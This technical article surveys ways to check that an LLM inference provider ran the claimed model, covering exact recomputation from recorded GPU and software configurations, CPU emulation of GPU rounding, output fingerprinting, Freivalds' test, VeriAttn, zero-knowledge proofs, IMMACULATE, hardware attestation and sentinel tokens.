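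A provider with several kinds of GPU has to divide them into separate groups, each with its own verifiers. It can't move requests from busy H100s to idle A100s unless the client has agreed to accept either, and the record must state which type was used. Verifiers also have to keep old types of GPU for as long as clients may want to check old answers. The methods that remove this restriction are still too slow or too limited for large models, so for now a marketplace that accepts any GPU has to either check results within a tolerance or run much more slowly.

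## Recomputing a provider's exact bits from its recorded configuration

Most served inference is deterministic under fixed conditions. Cankaya therefore argued in June 2026 that a provider can record those conditions and keep its fast kernels instead of switching to slower software, and a verifier can later recreate the run to check it exactly. EigenAI requires every provider and verifier to use the same GPU type and software, while Cankaya's method lets a provider use almost any configuration it is willing to record.

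The provider also needs to commit to a result that the verifier can compare with its own. Cankaya suggests hashing a single tensor from deep in the computation, such as the last layer's hidden state for the last token of a long text. Nearly everything the model computed earlier affects that tensor, so nearly any change to the computation produces a different hash. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes per answer.

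### What the provider records

Cankaya lists five items that decide the rounding:

1. **The type of GPU.** This determines how the tensor cores add numbers and which built-in tables the chip uses for functions such as exponentials.
2. **The exact weights, in the format the provider runs.** A label such as "4-bit" is not enough, because AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit formats, turn the same original weights into different numbers.
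3. **How the provider splits the model over several GPUs.** The record needs separate entries for prefill and decode, because some providers run them on different groups of GPUs.
4. **The software versions and any custom kernels.** These decide how each kernel divides its sums. Even PyTorch's normalization kernel adds in a different order in different versions.
5. **The batch size at each pass through the model.** Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so this needs one number per pass. If a pass mixes prefill and decode, the record must also give each request's length and phase.

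Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it takes little space to log. A server that runs 50 passes a second would record about 4.3 million numbers a day, or less than 10 megabytes at two bytes each. A provider with batch-invariant kernels could leave the batch size out.

The list covers only rounding, so the verifier also needs the temperature, seed and other sampling settings. It probably needs the state of the KV cache too.

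The recorded configuration may need more detail for mixture-of-experts models. The number of tokens each expert (a group of weights) receives depends on the contents of the other requests in the batch, so the batch size alone does not determine the shape of every matrix multiplication. Recording whole batches, which Cankaya offers as an alternative to logging their size, would solve this but would require storing other customers' prompts.

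### Do the same conditions give the same bits?

Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU models. On each GPU model, all ten runs gave identical hidden states. Two versions of the A100 also matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The matching results came from separate cards, so small manufacturing differences between chips do not seem to matter. The A40 did not match the A100, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The record must therefore name the GPU model and not just its generation.

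Three larger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.6 and a DeepSeek coding model, also gave identical token probabilities in repeated vLLM runs on texts of about 120,000 tokens. Each model was spread over several GPUs.

Kimi K2 Thinking was the only model in these tests that did not produce the same bits on repeated runs. Cankaya traced the problem to the step that unpacks its 4-bit integer weights. The cause is atomic additions, as in the ExLlama kernel for GPTQ weights. Better records would not fix this, so the provider has to switch kernels.

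### Imitating a GPU on a CPU

Without further tools, a verifier would need the same type of GPU as the provider. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator, a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. It has to copy several parts of the computation:

- **Tensor cores.** The emulator follows the kind of model that Khattak and Mikaitis worked out, which specifies how many products the chip adds at once and where it cuts off digits. In attention, it must add each new block to a running total instead of starting from zero, because the size of the total affects which digits the chip cuts off.
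- **Special functions.** Cankaya probed the GPU's built-in exponential and reciprocal functions exhaustively and uses those results in place of the CPU's own functions.
- **Library kernels.** A programming interface reveals which kernel NVIDIA's cuBLAS library chooses for any given matrix shape. Cankaya built a catalogue of these choices for each type of GPU. Hundreds of thousands of shapes fit in a few megabytes, and every kernel in the catalogue adds in one of four patterns.
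- **Compiler shortcuts.** A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. With three-digit numbers, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the product is first rounded to 1.02, but 0.0001 if rounding happens only at the end.

The emulator also rounds to bfloat16 wherever the GPU would store a result in that format.

Cankaya tested it on Qwen3-4B. In the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that follows attention, every value matched on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention block, all 71 million values matched for a 4,000-token text on the A100. A run of the full model on the A100 also matched.

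These results depend on the catalogue. Without it, the emulator copied the kernels of CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library. For a 256-token text on the L40, 42% of the feed-forward block's outputs then differed from those of cuBLAS, typically by one or two units in the last place.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced tensor-core arithmetic on a CPU. To find out which products a chip adds together, they gave some products huge values that cancel out. If the chip adds exactly those products first, they cancel before they can affect the small ones, and the result is the same as if the huge values had been zero. Their emulator matched the GPUs on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices.

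To reproduce the result of a single tensor-core instruction, a verifier needs to know only which GPU the provider used. The result of a large multiplication in a real inference engine also depends on how the kernel divides the sum, so Badash and colleagues' statement that the verifier needs to know only the GPU does not hold there. They leave attention and whole models to future work.

### What the emulator does not cover

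Cankaya's emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, while most leading models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya inspected the code of one Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model and found no type of arithmetic that the emulator doesn't support, but has not yet emulated such a model. The emulator also supports only NVIDIA chips.

On the H100, cuBLAS sometimes uses proprietary nvjet kernels, which the emulator cannot reproduce. In one multiplication for a 100-token text, 37.9% of the emulator's values were wrong. The errors disappear for texts of 250 tokens or more, so Cankaya calls this an edge case. But these kernels could affect much of the text that H100s generate, because a server decoding 100 simultaneous requests multiplies matrices of the same shape as in prefill for a 100-token text.

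Speed is also a problem. Cankaya describes the emulator as an unoptimized proof of concept, but estimates that sparse audits would need only tens to hundreds of CPUs. In the basic case, a verifier checks 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each per day, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. This would take three server CPUs if emulation had no overhead. Cankaya expects overhead to multiply that by at least ten, which brings the estimate to about 30 CPUs.

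Badash and colleagues measured much lower speeds than Cankaya estimated. Their emulator took 48 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 bfloat16 matrices as an H100 would. At that rate, one of Cankaya's requests would take almost five days, and 3,200 a day would need about 15,600 such computers. Their code isn't optimized either, and a server CPU is faster, but each CPU would have to work roughly 500 times faster to reach Cankaya's estimate. Until someone demonstrates that, a verifier with many answers to check needs GPUs of the right type.

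### Rounding as evidence of hardware and software

If each configuration rounds in its own way, the rounding errors in an answer are evidence of which configuration produced it. A client who pays extra for a model served on H100s could use them to check whether the provider is using cheaper chips. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2025) introduced a method for identifying the GPU architecture and software from a model's inputs and outputs.

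Cankaya measured how much of this evidence remains when the verifier replays the run on a different type of GPU without emulating the original. The measure divides the difference between the provider's results and the replay by the difference that the change of GPU alone would cause. A value near 1 means that the verifier can't detect a false entry in the record. Most of the tests compared an A100 with an H100:

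| What the record got wrong | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 4-bit format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Kernel for the same 4-bit weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each sum | 0.90 | not given |

Using a different GPU hides the smaller effects of batch size and the number of GPUs, so a verifier needs the same hardware or an accurate emulator to check either one.

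Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, identified configurations from the returned text alone, using prompts whose answers change easily. For example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% with the SGLang engine on an A100 and 56% with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine on an H100, so under greedy decoding the answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

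They collected answers from 30 configurations, which combined four inference engines, six attention kernels and three types of GPU, and trained a classifier to recognise each component. At temperatures above zero, they sent each prompt 50 times. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy over three models:

| Component | Random guess | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
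| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention kernel | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At a temperature of zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify every component. But the classifier had been trained on answers from the same 30 configurations under the same conditions, so it only had to find the matching one. When the server used a batch size that was not in the training data, its accuracy in identifying the GPU fell to between 68% and 97%, depending on the model.

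The method also requires reference copies of every configuration the provider might use, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A text fingerprint can therefore give a client reason to doubt a provider that uses common open-source software, but exact recomputation is much stronger evidence.

### What a pass and a failure mean

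Matching bits are clear evidence that the provider ran the claimed model, because a different model would almost never produce the same hidden state. If the verifier also repeats the sampling step, it can catch a provider that generated the answer with a small model and then passed it through the large one.

Recomputing the exact bits takes more computing time than a tolerance check. Because prefill and decode round differently, the verifier has to generate the answer again, token by token, instead of using one prefill pass. On a GPU, it must also fill the rest of the batch to match the recorded size.

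Cankaya spreads this work over many requests by checking whole batches. The 3,200 requests in the estimate come from 50 batches of 64. The earlier 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its work assumes that the false records are scattered at random. If the provider misreports whole batches, the verifier effectively has only 50 samples, and the chance falls to about 5%. An emulator could avoid this by recomputing one request from each of 3,200 batches, since it needs the batch size but doesn't have to compute the other requests.

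A failed check is harder to interpret. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, gives three possible explanations: the recorded configuration was wrong, there was a technical fault, or the provider did not run the claimed work. Verifiers can't tell which from the mismatched hash alone. If they treat every failure as cheating, they will punish honest providers for faults such as bad memory chips, but if they accept every excuse, dishonest providers will blame their hardware.

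Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how to investigate failures, but does not specify the details. A provider could make such investigations easier by storing a short activation fingerprint with each hash. The distance between the fingerprints would help distinguish a small numerical difference from a different model.

### Choosing which configuration to report

An exact match shows that the recorded configuration produced the answer, but not that the client agreed to that configuration. A provider that sold 8-bit weights but truthfully records 4-bit ones will pass, and so will one whose recorded custom kernel skips part of the computation. The client has to compare the record with the contract and know what any custom code does.

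A provider can also use ordinary differences between configurations to choose an answer. In the World Cup example, a provider with both systems could run the question on each, return the answer it prefers and record the system that produced it. Recomputing from that record would match every bit. The parties can prevent this by fixing the GPU and software before the client sends its request.

The batch size is harder to fix because it depends on how many other customers are using the server. A provider could run a prompt at several batch sizes and keep the answer it likes best, and the 80 different answers in Thinking Machines' test suggest how much choice this would give it. But it could only choose among answers the agreed model actually gives, which is less freedom than an attacker has inside a tolerance.

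Recording whole batches would make a false batch size harder to defend, because the provider would have to produce the other requests. In the system in Cankaya's working paper, devices on the network cables also hash all traffic entering and leaving the servers, so the other requests must appear in that traffic too. A provider could still send itself extra requests to reach the batch size it wants.

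Recomputing the output cannot expose some false records, even on identical hardware. When batch sizes of 4 and 5 give the same output, a provider could process five requests and report four. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, an earlier post by Cankaya, reports that running other work on the same GPU at the same time doesn't change the output either.

States that monitor each other's computing want to find unreported requests, though a client who only wants a correct answer has no reason to care about them. Cankaya suggests that these states could require kernels whose results depend on the batch size. That rule would forbid the batch-invariant kernels that make ordinary checks easier.

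### Will providers disclose their configurations?

Providers have good reasons to keep these records private. Batch sizes show how busy a service is, and custom kernels may be trade secrets. Wimbauer and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows which engine a provider uses can target its known weaknesses. They cite three serious vulnerabilities published in 2026, two in vLLM and one in SGLang, that let attackers run code on a server. Secrecy gives limited protection, though, since their method can identify common engines from the answers.

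In Cankaya's system, the records never leave the provider's building. The verifier receives only hashes and picks some of them to check. The provider then sends the matching data to a sealed room with at least three separate computers, including one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The computers repeat the run and must agree before any result leaves the room. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the chosen hashes passed.

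GPUs are too complex for either side to trust fully, so a simpler trusted computer can give them the inputs but not the expected result. A compromised GPU then can't copy the provider's claimed answer.

This arrangement may suit a treaty between states, but it costs far too much for an ordinary client who wants to check a few answers. That client needs a provider willing to share its configuration, or an auditor paid jointly by many clients.

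### One unrecorded software change

An honest provider can fail every exact check because of a change it didn't notice. In Chen's experiment, one environment variable switched vLLM between its two 8-bit integer kernels and changed every answer. The vLLM version, the weights and the GPU stayed the same, so a record listing only those would look correct.

vLLM normally chooses the kernel when it loads the model, based on the hardware and its settings. It reports the choice only in its debug log, a detailed record meant for developers. A provider could therefore restart its server, get a different kernel and keep submitting the old configuration. Under a scheme like Lin and Zhang's, a single audit could then cost it a week's earnings. A tolerance check on each matrix multiplication would probably have passed, because the two kernels differed so little.

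Recording the full software container, including its settings, would prevent many of these mistakes. For the rest, the provider would have to log which kernels ran.

The verifier can investigate a hash mismatch by trying other configurations. If a different kernel reproduces the hash, the provider ran the right model but recorded its configuration incorrectly. If 4-bit weights reproduce it, the verifier has strong evidence of fraud. But each attempt requires another full replay, and the verifier can only try software it has. The parties would also have to limit how often a provider may correct its record, because unlimited corrections would let it choose a convenient configuration after the fact.

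## Checks for clients who cannot re-run the model

Fingerprint checks, dispute games and exact recomputation all need someone who has the weights and can run the model again. A client without such help can still run statistical tests on the returned text, but it can confirm a single answer only with evidence that takes much less computation to check than to produce.

### Freivalds' test

Checking a matrix multiplication takes far less work than doing one. In 1977, the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds described a test for a claimed product $C=AB$ of two $n\times n$ matrices. The client picks a random vector $r$ and checks whether

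$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Each of the three steps multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes $n^2$ multiplications, while computing $AB$ takes $n^3$. For $n=4{,}096$, the test needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

Suppose the matrices are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

and the provider returns 51 instead of 50. With $r=(1,2)$, the client gets $Br=(17,23)$ and $A(Br)=(63,143)$. The provider's matrix gives $Cr=(63,145)$, so the test fails. With $r=(1,0)$ the client would have missed the error, because the zero hides the second column. To make this unlikely, the client can draw $r$ from a large range and keep only remainders after division by a prime $p$. A wrong product then passes with a probability of at most $1/p$, however small the error is. The provider must return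 $C$ before it learns $r$, since otherwise it could choose errors that cancel.

Now let $B$ contain fractions, and let the provider round its results to three digits:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.512&0.623\\0.734&0.845\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}1.980&2.313\\4.472&5.249\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}1.98&2.31\\4.47&5.25\end{pmatrix}$$

With $r=(1,2)$ again, $A(Br)$ is $(6.606, 14.970)$ and $Cr$ is $(6.60, 14.97)$. The difference of 0.006, called the residual, comes from rounding, so the test needs a tolerance. If the client accepts residuals of up to 0.012, the honest provider passes. A provider that changed 5.25 to 5.35 would leave a residual of 0.2 and fail, but one that changed it to 5.255 would pass. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets the tolerance at three times the residual that correct products leave on the same device in the same number format. In its tests,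 a corrupted product left a residual of 0.00201, above the tolerance of 0.000606.

*Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves no computation when a matrix multiplies a single vector, because that product already takes only $n^2$ multiplications. This happens in decode when a server handles one request. A client can restore the saving by checking all the tokens of a finished answer together. The client also needs the weights themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that a commitment to secret weights is not enough, because an auditor cannot use a hash of the weights to multiply them by a vector.

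On GPUs, the test can take longer than its amount of arithmetic suggests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) ran it with ten random vectors. Processing the vectors one at a time took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication for small matrices, and 3% to 12% as long for matrices of at least 16,384 by 16,384. Grouping the ten vectors into one matrix made the same arithmetic six to seven times faster on an H100.

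To run the test, a remote client needs the result of every matrix multiplication. For Llama 3.1 70B, these results total about 13 megabytes per token in bfloat16, or 13 gigabytes for a 1,000-token text. The test is therefore more practical for a verifier inside the provider's own server.

### Verifiable attention

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* presents VeriAttn, a system that checks the GPU's work from an enclave, a protected part of the CPU's memory that the provider cannot read or alter. Earlier systems of this kind converted weights and inputs to integers, which removes rounding differences and makes Freivalds' test exact. VeriAttn keeps floating-point numbers and tolerates the rounding differences.

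To set the tolerance $\epsilon$, the enclave takes FP16 results from honest GPU runs, computes their residuals in FP32 and doubles the largest. It draws the entries of its secret vector $w$ from a standard normal distribution. If $D=C-AB$ is the error in the GPU's result, each entry of $Dw$ is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the length of that row of $D$. Let $\sigma$ be the length of the longest row. The probability that $\tau$ independent checks all miss the error is then at most

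$$\left(2\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)-1\right)^{\tau}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. VeriAttn uses ten checks:

| Size of the error, $\sigma$ | Limit on the chance that one check misses it | Limit for ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon/3$ | 99.7% | 97% |
| $\epsilon$ | 68% | 2.2% |
| $10\epsilon$ | 8% | about $10^{-11}$ |

The formula gives strong protection against errors well above the tolerance and almost none against an attacker who stays below it.

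Freivalds' test works only for linear operations, so VeriAttn checks the exponentials in softmax differently. If $y_i=e^{s_i}$ for every score $s_i$, then for any whole numbers $a_i$,

$$\ln\prod_i y_i^{a_i} = \sum_i a_i s_i$$

For scores of 1 and 2, the GPU should return the exponentials 2.718 and 7.389. If the enclave's secret numbers $a_i$ are 3 and 1, the enclave computes $\ln(2.718^3\times7.389)$, which is about 5, and compares it with $3\times1+1\times2=5$. This takes one logarithm per row instead of an exponential for every token. The probability that a provider can change several values so that their errors cancel exactly is at most $1/N_a$, where $N_a$ is the number of values each $a_i$ can take. This check also has a calibrated tolerance.

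On Qwen3-14B, the checks were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the work in the enclave. They caught all 1,000 faults planted for each type of check and wrongly rejected none of 1,000 honest runs. But the faults were random changes of at least 1%, while an attacker would look for small changes that work together. The honest runs show only that the false-rejection rate is probably below 0.3%. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so a 1,000-token answer involves 40,000 attention steps. With that many steps, even a much lower rate could cause frequent false alarms.

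### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing secret data such as the weights. The provider commits to its weights in advance and sends a proof with the answer. The client can check the proof without a GPU or the weights.

Like Freivalds' test, these proofs replace a long computation with a few random checks. The provider expresses the model's steps as equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so if the verifier chooses from $p$ points, a false equation passes with probability at most $d/p$. This argument requires the rules of algebra to hold exactly, which they don't in floating point, where the order of addition can change the result. Proof systems therefore work in a finite field, such as the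 integers modulo a large prime.

The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a page on the proof system zkLLM, states that these methods need fixed-point arithmetic. Fixed point stores each number as an integer with a known scale. With a scale of 256, 0.3 becomes 77 and 0.7 becomes 179. The model divides their product, 13,783, by 256 and rounds the result to 54, which represents about 0.211 instead of 0.21. The proof must also cover this rounding. For functions such as exponentials, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

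Fixed-point arithmetic removes rounding differences, as integer-only inference does, but the proof then covers a fixed-point version of the model. *deep prove*, the code page for a newer system, reports that its 12-bit version of GPT-2 has a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the floating-point original. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so it doesn't show how often the two versions pick different tokens. A provider that generated its answer in bfloat16 might be unable to prove it, because the fixed-point model could choose a different token when the top scores are nearly equal.

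zkLLM, from 2024, made such proofs possible for models with billions of weights, but very slowly. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, ran it on Llama-2-7B with an A100. It took about six minutes to prove one token and ten hours to prove 100.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) reduces the work by proving that a finished sequence is correct instead of encoding the whole generation process. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and a client can check the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. On one machine, proving a 1,000-token answer from GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, still takes almost six minutes.

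Newer systems handle larger models. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company Attestable reported 53 tokens per second in August 2026 for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. Its system converts matrix multiplications to integers but proves the other operations in floating point. Attestable had not named its proof system when it announced this speed, so clients could not judge how hard it would be to forge a proof.

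*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November. FlashProve is meant partly to expose routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Proving every answer would therefore be far too expensive for most services, but proving one in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9.5% to the computing cost.

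A provider can also prove only parts of an answer. *Seal, Then Sample* does this with randomly chosen groups of layers, for models of up to 70 billion weights. The random-path checks of Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), described earlier, take milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. Both methods give a weaker guarantee than a full proof. If a provider forged the values in one layer of an 80-layer model, a check of eight random layers would miss it 90% of the time.

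### IMMACULATE: proving a distance

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, let the provider keep both its fast floating-point software and its secret weights. The provider proves how far its run was from the claimed model, so the method tolerates rounding:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision weights.
2. For every request, it records the logits behind each choice of token, and behind each choice of expert in a mixture-of-experts model. It sends a hash of this record with the answer. A shortened record needs about 1 kilobyte per token.
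3. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model again, forcing it to make the same choices so that near-ties cannot send the two runs in different directions. It proves the distances between the recorded logits and the new ones.
5. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens have a large distance.

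One distance used to compare two runs is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. If one run gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. For LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest bfloat16 runs, 1.7% with FP8, and 11% when the provider substituted the 8-billion-weight model.

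Guo and colleagues chose thresholds using 600 sample prompts, then measured how often they flagged a single dishonest answer. The ranges cover three sets of questions:

| Claimed model | Caught when run in FP8 | Caught when replaced by a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 5.3% to 9.7% | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3% to 3.6% | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0% to 5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0% to 10.3% | not tested |

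A client therefore learns little about quantization from one answer, but an auditor can combine results from thousands. With 3,000 audits a day, a provider that used FP8 for every request would get at least 39 flags a day on average. One that used FP8 for only a tenth of its requests would get about four. Guo and colleagues reject a provider that gets four or more flags in a day, so even that provider would very likely fail within a month.

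This rule depends on a false-positive rate of at most one in 100,000, which was estimated by fitting a curve to the largest distances measured on honest answers. Confirming that rate directly would take about 300,000 honest answers with none flagged. All the tests used one type of GPU, so honest providers with other hardware may be flagged more often.

Recording the logits reduced throughput by 1% or less, but an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, even though the prototype ran the reference model in a CPU enclave instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof. At that rate, 3,000 audits would take as much machine time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests. That is a small fraction of a day's inference for a company with billions of requests a day, but more than a day's inference for a provider with a million.

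IMMACULATE also covers billing for hidden reasoning tokens that the model never generated, because the proof includes the token count. Text tests cannot detect this fraud. Guo and colleagues support the claim with a mathematical argument but did not test it. They assume that the provider cheats to save money, which excludes a provider that spends extra computing power to pass off another model's answers.

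### Trusted hardware

A client can rely on hardware to identify the program that produced the numbers, instead of checking the numbers themselves. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make processors that run code in protected memory and sign a certificate, called an attestation, identifying that code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the client can compare the attestation with a published fingerprint of the source code before sending an encrypted prompt. If the attested code also checks a hash of the weights, the client knows which model the code loaded.

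Rounding does not matter with attestation, because the client accepts whatever the attested code computes. For the same reason, attestation does not reveal bugs in that code. Guo and colleagues cite a modest overhead of about 20% on an H100. Older GPUs and many other AI chips lack an enclave, and VeriAttn is designed for servers that have one only on the CPU.

Attestation requires the client to trust the chip maker's design and signing keys. The client must also trust that nobody has tampered with the machine, even though the provider it wants to check controls that machine. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection, as noze points out. Attestation therefore protects a client better against a dishonest employee or a hacked server than against a provider willing to attack its own hardware.

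### Hiding a test inside a private prompt

Some clients pay extra for private inference, in which the provider computes on a prompt it cannot read. Pal and colleagues use this secrecy to hide a test in the prompt. The client inserts three random tokens, called sentinels, and sets the attention mask so that the sentinels and the real prompt do not affect each other. A trusted party has already computed the agreed model's logits for many such triples, so the client looks up the logits for its triple and compares them with the ones the provider returned.

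The comparison allows for rounding differences. Pal and colleagues sum the absolute differences over all the logits and recommend a limit of 15 to 20. In honest runs, changing the batch size gave a sum of at most 10.9. The smallest dishonest change, one more training step, gave at least 471, and storing the weights in 8 bits gave at least 3,499. They did not vary the GPU type or kernels, but the gap between 10.9 and 471 leaves room to raise the limit if those produce larger differences.

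With a 100-token prompt, a provider has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing where the sentinels are. But it can skip one token at random and still pass 97% of the time, because that token is probably part of the real prompt and not a sentinel. To prevent this, a second version adds one of 100 noise patterns to every prompt token, and a small trained network identifies each token's pattern from the model's final hidden states with about 99% accuracy. If the network's errors were independent, it would make at least one error in 63% of honest 100-token runs, so the client would have to allow some mismatches.

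The test adds almost no overhead to private inference, but private inference is itself slow. Pal and colleagues timed SIGMA, a method in which two servers each hold an unreadable share of the data. With Llama-2-7B, SIGMA took 22 seconds to produce one token and 38 minutes to produce 100. That is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, but still impractical for most uses.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports a two-server protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. The client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the client stores only 179 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. Both servers may be dishonest as long as they do not collude, so the client has to find two providers that it trusts not to work together.
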